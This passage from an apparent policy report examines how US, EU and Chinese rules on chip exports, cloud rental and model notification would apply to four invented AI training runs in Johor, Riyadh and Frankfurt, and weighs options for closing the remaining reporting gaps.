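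Beijing can also keep the same records from other governments. The Data Security Law bars organizations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval from Chinese authorities. If Alibaba keeps its Johor billing records in Hangzhou, it needs Beijing's permission to give them to an American investigator, though Malaysia can put pressure on the company's local subsidiary.

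At home, Chinese developers must also complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering people in China a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. Lantern would have to do this for a public chatbot, wherever it trained the model. The requirement applies at launch and exempts models not offered to the public, so Beijing would not learn from it that a training run was starting in Johor.

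### China's draft controls on AI exports

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export-control list. They would ban exports of 14 and require a license for the other 26. The AI entries include large models, agents and computing clusters. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣 Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Wind Window, lists clusters only among the technologies that would need a license.

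Under China's draft controls, large-model technology would need a license if the model took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that the draft does not specify which rankings count.

The first number is the same as California's threshold, but the second can catch much smaller runs. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Its training takes

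6 × 5 × 10^10 × 3 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below even the EU's threshold. Beijing would restrict exports of this model's technology, while the EU would not presume that it carries systemic risk.

The commerce ministry says the main test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), a report by China's state news agency Xinhua, gives the ministry's answers for several kinds of overseas business. Some of the results in this table come directly from the ministry, and the last three are inferences from its explanations.

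| Activity | Result under the draft |
|---|---|
| A foreign customer uses a restricted Chinese model through an app, website or programming interface | Not covered |
| A Chinese developer installs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad | License, which can be automatic |
| A Chinese company builds and runs its own data center abroad with restricted technology | Automatic license |
| A Chinese developer installs a restricted model on another company's machines abroad | Ordinary license |
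| Huawei ships finished Ascend servers to Egypt | Probably not covered |
| A Thai developer trains its own model on Alibaba's machines in Bangkok | Not covered |

China's commerce ministry said in answers to reporters that products made with the listed technologies are mostly outside the controls (*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). On that basis, Huawei could probably sell the servers freely but would need a license to hand over the know-how for building a large cluster.

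The Thai developer's run would give Beijing no new information, because the developer's model is not Chinese technology. Alibaba might have had to file for a license when it equipped the data center. Even an automatic license requires a filing, so the ministry would learn that Alibaba was exporting cluster technology to Thailand, but not who later rented the machines.

For Chinese developers, the draft would favor Chinese-owned regions over rented clusters. A company could get an automatic license to install a restricted model in its own Singapore data center but would face a fuller review if it used Selat's machines. The US headquarters rule favors rented clusters instead, at least for Nvidia chips.

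The draft's treatment of training abroad is less clear. Researchers at major Chinese AI labs have asked whether it covers training on foreign-owned servers, EconoTimes reports, citing Reuters. Lantern's weights would be created in Johor, so sending them home would be an import into China. But Lantern would first have to send its training code from Hangzhou to Johor, which could be an export of technology. Its run is a tenth of the size set in the first test, so it would need a license only if its technology met one of the other tests.

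The comment period on the new list closed on 15 November, but the list was still a draft in early December. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that companies have nevertheless had to register three kinds of transfer since 16 October: sales of the listed technologies to foreign owners, licenses to use them abroad, and deals that give a foreign entity control. A simple rental does not seem to fit any of these, as long as Lantern keeps control of its code and model.

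The draft could more easily cover a move to Singapore. A Chinese developer that relocates there might escape the American headquarters rule, but transferring its listed technology to a new Singaporean company would transfer ownership abroad. Rong connects the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese authorities prohibited the sale in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over.

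Beijing is unlikely to routinely share what it learns from these filings with Washington. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. China could use the channel to warn the United States about an accident during a training run, but AsiaOne's account mentions no duty to report runs that go as planned.

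## Four training runs put through the tests

A government may learn of a training run from a chip license, a developer's notice or an inspection, and each depends on different facts. The four runs below are invented, but the chip models are real. Lantern, the Hangzhou developer, trains two models in Johor. A Saudi company trains one on Huawei's chips in Riyadh, and a German start-up trains one in Tencent's Frankfurt region.

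### How long a run takes

The same formula gives the length of each run:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved)

Outsiders usually have to guess the share of peak performance that a training run achieves. This share is an average over the whole run, so it should account for time chips spend waiting for data and for stoppages after failures. These estimates use 40% for Nvidia's chips, as before, and an assumed 30% for Huawei's.

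NVIDIA, which makes the H100, lists its peak as 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero. Developers rarely train that way, so the useful peak is half as high, about 989 trillion. *SGEMM-cube* (2025), a paper on Huawei's chips, uses the same number.

For the B200, an NVIDIA data sheet lists 36,000 trillion operations per second for a board of eight chips, again with sparsity. Without sparsity, that is 2,250 trillion per chip, which matches the figure in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*. Using the figures with sparsity would halve the estimated length of a run.

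Published speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910C differ slightly. The chip has two dies (pieces of silicon) in one package, and *Ascend to Science* (2026) gives 378.9 trillion operations a second for each, or about 758 trillion in total. Huawei's rounded figure is 800 trillion. This estimate uses 780 trillion, about halfway between the two totals.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Assumed share of peak |
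|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | 40% |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 trillion | about 15,830 | 40% |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 trillion | about 12,500 | 30% |

### Run 1: 20,000 B200s in Johor

Lantern wants to train a model using 10^26 FLOP, ten times the compute of its run in the earlier examples, and sell it only in China. Selat, the Malaysian operator, orders 20,000 B200s for the job in December 2026.

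10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 5.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 64 days

If Lantern reached only 30% of peak, the run would take 86 days, and at 50% it would take 51.

Selat's supplier needs a US license for two separate reasons. The chips total 720 million TPP, 60 times the threshold in the remote-access rule, and they will serve a Chinese company. Shipping them to Malaysia also requires a license, whoever the customer is. Lantern could not avoid the remote-access requirement by renting through a Thai middleman, because the BIS rule covers "direct or indirect access" to the computing.

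The supplier and Selat both have to find out who owns or controls Lantern. The customer-identification proposal would add nothing here.

As long as Lantern keeps to its plan, no one has to tell a Western government about the model itself. If Lantern also intended to sell the model in the EU, it would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the run would exceed 10^25 FLOP, a level the run would pass on its seventh day. Almost any fine-tuning would take the model over California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would matter if Lantern did business in the state.

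Several parties would know about the cluster without any report. SemiAnalysis puts the B200's total power use, including its share of the other equipment, at roughly 1.7 kilowatts, so this cluster would draw about 34 megawatts. The utility and the building's owner would notice that. Selat would see a single customer keeping 20,000 linked chips busy for two months. BIS would learn about the chips and their stated purpose from the license application, but not when training began.

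If Selat had bought the chips in 2025 and was already renting them to Lantern when the rule came out, it would have until 17 February 2027 to get a license, and a run that started by 14 December would finish in time. Moving the new cluster to Norway would remove the Malaysian requirement but leave the one that depends on Lantern's headquarters. If a Thai developer with no Chinese parent replaced Lantern in Johor, only the Malaysian requirement would remain.

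If Selat had an American parent company, only the Malaysian requirement would no longer apply. The exporter would then have to file the monthly reports that Stan describes, but those cover shipments, not training.

A cluster this large may exist. The 249 racks that Megaspeed apparently ordered for Alibaba have a combined speed of 44,820 petaflops, equal to that of 19,920 B200s, but no public record confirms that they were delivered. Company filings do support the existence of ByteDance's B200 cluster in Norway, but it is about a tenth as large.

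### Run 2: 750 H100s, just under the threshold

Now suppose Lantern is in less of a hurry. It rents 750 H100s that Selat bought in 2024 and has kept in Johor since, and uses them to train a model with 10^25 FLOP.

10^25 ÷ (750 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 3.4 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 390 days

Together, the 750 chips have about 11.9 million TPP, just under the threshold of 12 million, so the remote-access rule does not require a license. If Selat had to buy them today, however, its supplier would need a license to send them to Malaysia. Staying under the threshold only helps with chips that are already there or are going to a country where shipments don't need a license.

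Lantern would benefit little from newer chips. A cluster can perform at most 750,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second (12,000,000 TPP divided by 16) without exceeding the threshold, whichever chips it uses. At 40% of that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes at least 386 days and 10^26 takes more than ten years. Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these times, because a chip's TPP stays the same when it runs twice as fast on numbers half as long.

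AI advances quickly, and few developers would want to release a model whose training began 13 months earlier. Using fewer chips for longer wouldn't raise the rental cost. At $2 per chip-hour, 750 chips for 390 days cost about $14 million, the same as 8,000 chips for 36 days.

The threshold does less to prevent smaller runs that can still produce important models. In about 130 days, Lantern's 750 chips could perform the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3.

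Selat still has to check who Lantern is, and it is close to the license threshold. If a second Chinese customer rented a single server of eight H100s, the total would be 758 chips and just over 12 million TPP. That would trigger the license requirement if BIS adds different customers together, but the rule is unclear on whether it does.

Lantern might try to double its speed by renting another 750 chips from a different operator. The definition of linked data centers that Morrison Foerster describes is based on how the networks connect and share work, and does not mention common ownership. BIS could therefore argue that the two sites were linked, and together far above the threshold, if Lantern trained one model across both. Its case would be much weaker if each site trained a separate model.

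If Lantern plans to sell the model in Europe, and fine-tuning will take it over the EU threshold, the Commission could hear about the run more than a year before it ends. If Lantern sells only in China, no one has to report the run to a Western government.

Almost nobody outside the deal would notice. The chips would draw less than a megawatt before cooling, too little to stand out among Johor's many data centers. Johor almost certainly has clusters of this size. Megaspeed's records list orders for about 27,600 H100s, though they don't show how the company divided them among customers.

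### Run 3: 38,400 Ascend chips in Riyadh

Dhow, an invented Saudi company with no Chinese owners, trains a model with 10^26 FLOP in Huawei Cloud's Riyadh region and sells it only to businesses in the Gulf. The training run uses 38,400 Ascend 910C chips, or 100 of Huawei's CloudMatrix384 systems. Each system has 48 servers with eight chips each, according to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025).

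10^26 ÷ (38,400 × 7.8 × 10^14 × 0.3) ≈ 1.1 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 129 days

Dhow's run would take 133 days using the chip's lower published peak speed and 126 using the higher one, so the disagreement about the chip's speed hardly matters. The share of peak that Dhow reaches matters more. At 40%, it would finish in 97 days. Dhow would have more trouble than an Nvidia customer saving time with 8-bit training. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), the chip supports 8-bit integers, but developers who train at 8 bits normally use a floating-point format.

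Huawei will want to know who is paying, but no Western law in force effectively requires anyone to identify Dhow. The customer-identification proposal would not cover Huawei. The ownership checks in the remote-access rule might formally apply to Huawei, but BIS could not make it carry them out.

The cluster's total of about 480 million TPP is 40 times the remote-access threshold. That makes no difference, because Dhow is not Chinese.

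If BIS is right about the 910C, Dhow and Huawei may both be taking a legal risk by using it, and Huawei would have needed a license to ship the chips to Riyadh. Huawei will not apply for one, so BIS will not learn of the cluster from a license application.

Dhow has no reporting duty in the United States or Europe as long as it sells only in the Gulf. If it released the model's weights publicly, it would probably be offering the model in the EU and would then have to notify the Commission, because the training run was ten times the EU's threshold. If a Chinese company bought Dhow, the remote-access rule might require a license, though BIS could do little to enforce it.

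Huawei would know about the run, and the Chinese government could probably find out by asking Huawei. Saudi Arabia's communications regulator would know that Huawei operates a data center in Riyadh, but would not routinely hear about one customer's project. The cluster's electricity use would be hard to overlook, though. It has the computing power of about 30,000 H100s, which would draw nearly 40 megawatts before cooling, and Ascend chips need more electricity for the same work.

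There is no public evidence of such a cluster outside China. It would contain 27 times as many chips as the training cluster Huawei offered Egypt, and about a tenth of the 910C systems Huawei says are in use worldwide. Huawei might instead rent Dhow a cluster in southern China, where Chinese identity checks would apply.

It is also unclear why a Saudi company would choose this option. If Humain received all the chips Washington has approved for it, equivalent to 35,000 GB300s, those chips could finish the same 100,000-chip run in 33 hours. Dhow would be more likely to turn to Huawei if it could not get time on those chips or did not want to accept the security and reporting conditions attached to them.

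### Run 4: a German start-up in Tencent's Frankfurt region

Weser, a hypothetical start-up in Bremen, rents 4,000 H100s from Tencent Cloud in Frankfurt. It plans to train a model with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and sell it across the EU.

1.5 × 10^25 ÷ (4,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 9.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 110 days

Weser has to notify the European Commission because the run exceeds 10^25 FLOP and the model is for the EU market. Weser knows the size in advance, so its two weeks to do so start no later than the beginning of training. If it had instead planned a smaller model and kept training past that size, the total would pass 10^25 FLOP on about day 73, and the notice would be due by day 87, three weeks before the end of the run.

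Tencent does not have to report to the Commission, and Weser's notice does not have to mention Tencent. Weser would normally not have to give notice if it kept the model for its own research, trained a smaller one, or only lightly fine-tuned someone else's.

Weser does not need a US license to rent the chips, but Tencent's supplier may have needed one under the headquarters rule to provide them, depending on when Tencent got them. If the chips are in the zone Tencent opened in Frankfurt in March 2026, the supplier very probably needed a license.

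Tencent might instead be renting the chips from another company and selling time on them under its own name. That company would then be providing Tencent with the computing power of the 4,000 chips, about 63 million TPP, which is more than five times the remote-access threshold. The supplier could therefore need a license even though the final user is German.

A missing license might not stop the run, because BIS is lenient toward "bona fide" data center operators. It isn't clear whether Tencent would count as one if it had received the chips unlawfully. Weser would be wise to ask before it signs, since losing its cluster on day 60 could ruin the company.

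The customer-identification proposal would not make Tencent identify Weser, but the remote-access rule formally requires Tencent to check whether Weser has Chinese owners.

Tencent lists three zones in Frankfurt and might have 4,000 H100s there, but no public source shows that it does. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reports a claim that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips while the status of the headquarters rule was in doubt. That total does not show which companies bought the chips or where they are.

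### Two common mistakes

In two of these cases, the provider's nationality is a poor guide to whether Western rules apply. Lantern's 20,000-chip deal involves no Chinese provider, but it needs a US license because the customer is Chinese. Weser's provider is Chinese, but on the facts given, Weser's run is the only one of the four that a developer must report to a Western authority.

The provider's nationality does matter under the chip rules. If Weser moved from Tencent to Amazon in Frankfurt, the headquarters rule would no longer be a concern, but Weser's duty to the Commission would stay the same. The remote-access rule would still require a license if Lantern moved from Selat to an American company's data center in Johor.

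A chip license does not by itself give BIS a report on the models trained with those chips. If BIS licensed the 20,000 B200s, Lantern could use them over a year for five training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, for more than 50 runs of 10^25 FLOP each, or only to answer customers' questions. BIS would not find out which unless it had attached a reporting condition to the license.

The tests that BIS applies to chips are also a poor guide to the models trained on them. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says that chips exported from the United States to China get the more lenient review if they have less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. An H100 meets both limits and a B200 exceeds both, regardless of the model being trained.

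Weser's duty to notify the Commission is separate from any chip license requirement, and meeting one would not satisfy the other.

| | Run 1: Lantern, 20,000 B200s in Johor | Run 2: Lantern, 750 H100s in Johor | Run 3: Dhow, 38,400 Ascend 910Cs in Riyadh | Run 4: Weser, 4,000 H100s in Frankfurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Selat (Malaysian) | Selat (Malaysian) | Huawei Cloud | Tencent Cloud |
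| Size and time | 10^26 FLOP, 64 days | 10^25 FLOP, 390 days | 10^26 FLOP, 129 days | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 110 days |
| Who must identify the customer | Selat and its supplier | Selat | Formally perhaps Huawei; no practical enforcement | Tencent, for Chinese ownership |
| US license | Yes, for two reasons | No, because the chips were already there | Probably, in BIS's view; nobody will apply | Not for Weser; for Tencent's chips if supplied since November 2023 |
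| Report on the model to a Western authority | None, unless Lantern enters the EU or Californian market | None, unless Lantern enters the EU market | None, unless Dhow enters the EU or Californian market | Weser notifies the European Commission |
| Who would know in practice | Selat, the landlord, the utility, and BIS from the license application | Selat | Huawei, the utility and possibly Beijing | Tencent and the European Commission |
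| Is such a cluster known to exist? | Orders of about this size; delivery unconfirmed | Almost certainly | No | Not publicly |

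## Ways to close the remaining gap, and the case against each

In all four runs, the company renting out the chips does not have to tell a Western government that a customer is training a large model. A government that wants to know could put a duty on the seller, the chip supplier, the host state or the developer. This table shows which options would cover Lantern's 20,000 Nvidia chips in Johor, Dhow's Huawei chips in Riyadh and Weser's cluster at Tencent in Frankfurt.

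| Option | Lantern (Johor) | Dhow (Riyadh) | Weser (Frankfurt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the US customer-identification rule | No | No | No |
| Remote Access Security Act, House text | Yes, if BIS writes the rules | On paper only | Possibly |
| Remote Access Security Act, Senate text | Yes, if BIS writes the rules | No | Probably not |
| Reporting conditions in chip licenses | Yes | No | Only if Tencent's supplier gets a license |
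| Common standard with host states | If Malaysia joins | If Saudi Arabia joins | If Germany joins |
| Chips that report their location | Location only | No | Location only |
| Wider duties on developers | Only if Lantern enters a market that has them | Only if Dhow does | Weser already reports |

### The academic case for customer checks

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued early on, in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, that the US government should require full checks on anyone who buys enough computing to train one of the most advanced models. BIS's proposal, which followed a few months later, would cover every foreign customer, however small. Egan and Heim suggested combining the approaches, with light checks for everyone and much stricter ones above a threshold.

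A provider can apply such a threshold by counting the chip-hours it bills. Performing 10^25 FLOP takes about 2.8 million H100-hours at the chip's full 16-bit speed, or 7 million at 40% of that speed. Egan and Heim propose warnings when a customer reaches, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. For Lantern's original 36-day run on 8,000 H100s, those warnings would come around days 18 and 29.

Customers might get around this the way some bank customers have. American banks have to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some people split large sums across accounts or days. Similarly, a developer could train a model for 18 days with one operator, save it half-finished and complete it with another, and neither operator would see the full run. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about large customers, but warn that this could conflict with US antitrust law.

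They also draw a lesson about enforcement from banking. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

Heim and colleagues compare compute providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board some people. They want providers to keep their systems secure, keep records, verify what customers say and sometimes cut customers off. BIS's 2024 proposal mostly covers keeping and passing on records. Verification would go further. For example, if Weser told the European Commission that its run took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, Tencent could check the figure against its own records.

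Both papers treat providers outside the scheme as a serious problem. Egan and Heim expected that a purely American scheme would push customers who value privacy toward countries with lighter rules. They recommended trying diplomacy first, then threatening to withhold American chips if that failed. That threat has little force against the Chinese providers, because Alibaba and Tencent already need a license for advanced American chips and Huawei makes its own.

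### Finishing the customer-identification rule

BIS could still turn its 2024 proposal into a final rule, though the requirement to report AI training would need a firmer legal basis. Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks, and in 2023 Microsoft had called for customer checks on advanced AI computing. A final rule would help investigators find a Chinese developer that rents from an American company or through a foreign reseller.

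This option would miss all four runs, because none of the sellers is American or resells American computing. It could even make matters worse if customers left American providers to avoid the checks.

Honest customers have little reason to leave, because a company that spends $14 million on computing has already given its bank most of the same information. The customers most likely to leave are those with something to hide, whom the government most wants to find. So American providers might lose little business, but the rule would still lose some of its value.

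Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a weaker measure, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to the news agency IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). A voluntary system would cost little, but a provider that reported a large customer would risk losing that customer's business. An operator like Selat would have even less reason to report its suspicions.

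### The Remote Access Security Act

US export law lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to that list, so BIS could require a license to rent out a chip that never moves. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026.

The bill would give the November remote-access rule a firmer legal basis. That rule works through the supply of chips, so it fits existing rentals poorly. If the bill became law, BIS could require a license for the rental itself. But the bill would not restrict anything on its own. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Freshfields, explains that BIS would have to decide which countries, items and uses to cover.

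Supporters in both parties call the current law a loophole. Representative Bill Huizenga said in the debate, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Democrat Gabe Amo argued that the bill had become more urgent because President Trump had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule without replacing it. Amo made this argument ten months before the November rule.

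The Senate has its own, considerably narrower version, S. 3519. Two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, back it, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The Senate column here follows a comparison in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank.

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
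|---|---|---|
| Whose access | Any foreign person's | Governments, companies and people of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| To what | Any item under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips |
| By what route | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | IaaS only |

The House text also requires the Commerce Secretary to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. With that finding, BIS could regulate Weser's use of Nvidia chips in Frankfurt, even though Weser is German. Representative Michael Baumgartner, who supports the bill, seems to have read it more narrowly. He told the House that it covered access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which describes the Senate text better than the House text.

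**Which cloud services to cover.** The Senate text covers only IaaS, but providers also sell platform as a service (PaaS). With PaaS, the provider manages much of the software as well as the machines, and Lantern would supply only its data and code. Lantern could train the same model on the same chips with either service. IAPS recommends adding PaaS, including managed services for training AI models, so that a developer can't avoid a license requirement by choosing a different product.

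The House definition also seems broad enough to cover software as a service (SaaS), finished programs that customers use over the internet. That would probably let BIS control foreigners' access to American AI models as well as to chips. IAPS points out that this issue has already come up. The Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on controls for military intelligence, and it was unclear whether those controls covered people who only used the models online.

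Opponents can reasonably object that the House text gives the executive branch power over a great deal of ordinary software to solve a problem involving a few thousand chips. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favors free markets, predicted in *AI Export Controls* that an earlier version of the bill would make it harder for adversaries to develop AI but would also limit innovation in the United States. Adding PaaS to the Senate text would answer much of the objection about ordinary software, since that text would still cover only four countries and listed items.

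Neither version requires anyone to report a training run. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says carrying out the law would require more customer checks, because a provider can't apply for a license without knowing who the customer is. BIS could add a reporting requirement when writing the rules.

The Remote Access Security Act may run out of time. An unofficial tracker, congress.wiki's *Remote Access Security Act*, shows that the House text went to the Senate Banking Committee, and an earlier version stalled in the Senate after September 2024. In July, Freshfields gave the bill "a meaningful chance" and suggested that Congress might attach it to the annual defense bill. Lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures to the defense bill in mid-November, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to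 the test* (Wen, 2026). By early December there was no sign that the Senate had passed the Act. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The November rule may have made the bill look less urgent, but it also gives data center operators a reason to challenge BIS's authority. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says a perceived gap in that authority helped the bill pass the House. If a court agreed that the gap exists, the bill would matter much more.

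### Reporting conditions in chip licenses

BIS could get reports on many large runs without waiting for Congress. When an operator applies for a license under the remote-access rule, BIS could require it to report any customer whose use passes 10^25 FLOP. BIS's licenses for G42 and Humain are a precedent.

This would cover Lantern's 20,000 B200s in Johor. It would miss everything on Huawei's chips, and also the second of the four runs, in which Lantern rents only 750 H100s that Selat already has and stays just under the license threshold. It also depends on operators applying for licenses, and a cloud executive told the Financial Times, "No one knows how to apply for this license", according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026).

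The reports would also be hard to verify. The Institute for Security and Technology sees enforcement problems even in the simpler licensing of H200s for China. BIS could make access to billing records a condition of the license, which would give its officers something to check, but it would need more officers in Southeast Asia.

Despite these problems, license conditions are probably the quickest way to learn about Chinese developers' runs on new Nvidia chips. An operator that wants those chips for a large Chinese customer cannot lawfully get them without applying for a license.

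### A common standard with host states

Only host governments can directly require reports from Alibaba's cloud region in Johor, Huawei's in Riyadh, and Selat. Egan and Heim suggest copying the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. It publishes standards that each member puts into its own law, and it lists countries that fail to apply safeguards. A separate network, the Egmont Group, lets 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information.

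Under a similar arrangement for computing, Selat would report Lantern's run to a Malaysian agency, which could share the report with its counterparts. China could take part. It is already a member of FATF, and Beijing would find a duty on both American and Chinese providers easier to accept than a US export rule.

Host states have a strong reason to refuse a reporting requirement. Wen describes the region's neutrality between Washington and Beijing as part of its appeal to investors. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne. If Malaysia required reports and Indonesia did not, some new projects would go to Indonesia instead.

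Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand could reduce that risk by acting together. A standard might also help their operators borrow, if lenders trusted certificates issued under it. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, said that projects with no clear way to comply with US rules could have trouble raising money (Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

Agreement would still take years, and the hardest question would be who sees the reports. The US government would want to know about Chinese developers, while Malaysia might agree to share only reports about accidents or crimes.

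### Chips that report their location

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least

2 × 3,800 ÷ 200,000 = 0.038 seconds

to answer a server in Singapore. A chip across the border in Johor can answer in a couple of milliseconds. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is close by, while a slow one might only mean that the network is busy.

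Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. Nvidia has since said it will require tracking software for overseas buyers. Location checks mainly help against smuggling. If Selat declares 8,000 chips in Johor and 3,000 of them stop responding to the checks, BIS can start by questioning Selat.

Location checks don't show who is using a chip, and they make Nvidia's chips harder to sell in China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors.

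More ambitiously, Heim and colleagues suggest that, with further research, "confidential computing" might let a customer prove facts about a run, such as what kind of data it used, without revealing the data or the model. That would help a government only if the customer had to provide the proof.

### Wider duties on developers

The EU's approach does not depend on who owns the data center. The Commission could make it more useful with fairly little effort by asking developers to state where they trained a model and who supplied the chips, and then asking the supplier to confirm the amount of computation. Heim and colleagues argue for using providers to check developers in this way.

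Lantern could still ignore EU rules by selling only in China and Malaysia. A government could require reports from every developer in the world, but it would have almost no way to punish one with no customers, staff or property on its territory.

However, a developer that does want European customers can't avoid the duty by switching clouds or chips, as it could with any of the measures aimed at American sellers or chips.

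### Do stricter rules send customers to Chinese clouds and Huawei chips?

People have made this objection to nearly every American proposal. Some commenters raised it in 2021, before BIS had drafted its customer checks. Feldgoise and Dohmen advised BIS in a comment to wait for allies before monitoring AI training, and Egan and Heim warned that a complete ban on cloud access for China could reduce American market share while China built up its own capacity.

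The objection is that customers might leave American cloud companies for Chinese ones, or might give up American chips for Chinese ones. Nobody has been able to test the first claim, because the customer-identification rule never took effect. The remote-access rule tests the second, but it had been in force for only 16 days by 5 December.

The rule's clearest effect so far is on the supply of Nvidia servers. Radar Digital reports that Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that they would not release orders of servers with Nvidia chips. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) calls the suspension temporary, although the Financial Times' sources were less sure. BIS requires a license for these sales but does not ban them, so the suspension goes further than the rule. It also affects buyers with no Chinese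 customers, who are the most likely to resent it enough to consider another supplier.

**Loans**

Banks stopped about $500 million of credit for Aolani's project for ByteDance, according to Radar Digital, and ByteDance might abandon the deal. Yicai Global reports that lenders delayed extending the loans of a company with a data center in Malaysia and many Chinese clients. These are single cases, but they are consistent with SemiAnalysis' count of more than $12 billion in delayed or canceled cloud business.

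**Investment in Malaysia.** Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, or 35.2% of all approved investment, Mustaffa reports. That shows how much Malaysia could lose, but there are no official figures yet for the period after the rule. Tan, the consultant in Johor, said that investors had become more selective but had not left. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) adds that the industry already faced questions about its financing and returns, so the rule would not be the only cause of a fall in investment next year.

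A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the capacity companies have signed up for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". But he also said operators reserve more electricity than they are sure to need, to lock in the price. Some of that capacity might never have been built anyway.

**Switching to Ascend.** The best-known switches began before the rule. Malaysia was considering Huawei chips in September. If it buys them, it will be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to a Bloomberg report translated in *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США* (Сизов, 2026). Huawei launched its overseas Ascend 950 service 11 days after the rule took effect, but had announced the date in September.

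Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving some of their Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips, which is the clearest sign of switching since the rule. An industry insider told Yicai Global that Chinese companies will build new computing centers with domestic servers next year, even if that is slower and less profitable. This suggests demand is moving back to China more than to Chinese clouds abroad.

Under the assumptions in the four runs, an Ascend 910C does useful training work at about 59% of the speed of an H100 and 26% of the speed of a B200. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a 910C would have to rent for less than about $1.18 to be better value, and for even less if the customer has to pay engineers to adapt its software. Reliable rental prices for Ascend chips abroad are hard to find. A customer that can still get Nvidia chips would need a large discount, or a political reason, to choose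 Huawei.

Huawei's limited production makes rapid displacement even less likely. It already has more demand than it can meet, so extra orders can't lead to many more chips until its factories expand. Over several years, those orders could matter more because they give Huawei money and a reason to expand. Yicai Global's insider expects the rule to speed up China's chip industry for that reason.

So the objection is weak as a prediction about 2027 but more serious for 2030. A European developer is unlikely to adopt Ascend chips just to avoid know-your-customer paperwork, but a Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Johor has few other options. If that developer moves its training run to Guangdong, Western governments will see even less of it, although the run may also be slower or smaller.

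### Beijing's position

China's government opposes the American chip controls and accuses Washington of stretching the idea of national security. After BIS's May 2025 guidance on Ascend chips, China's commerce ministry called the measures unilateral bullying and warned that anyone who helped carry them out might be breaking China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law.

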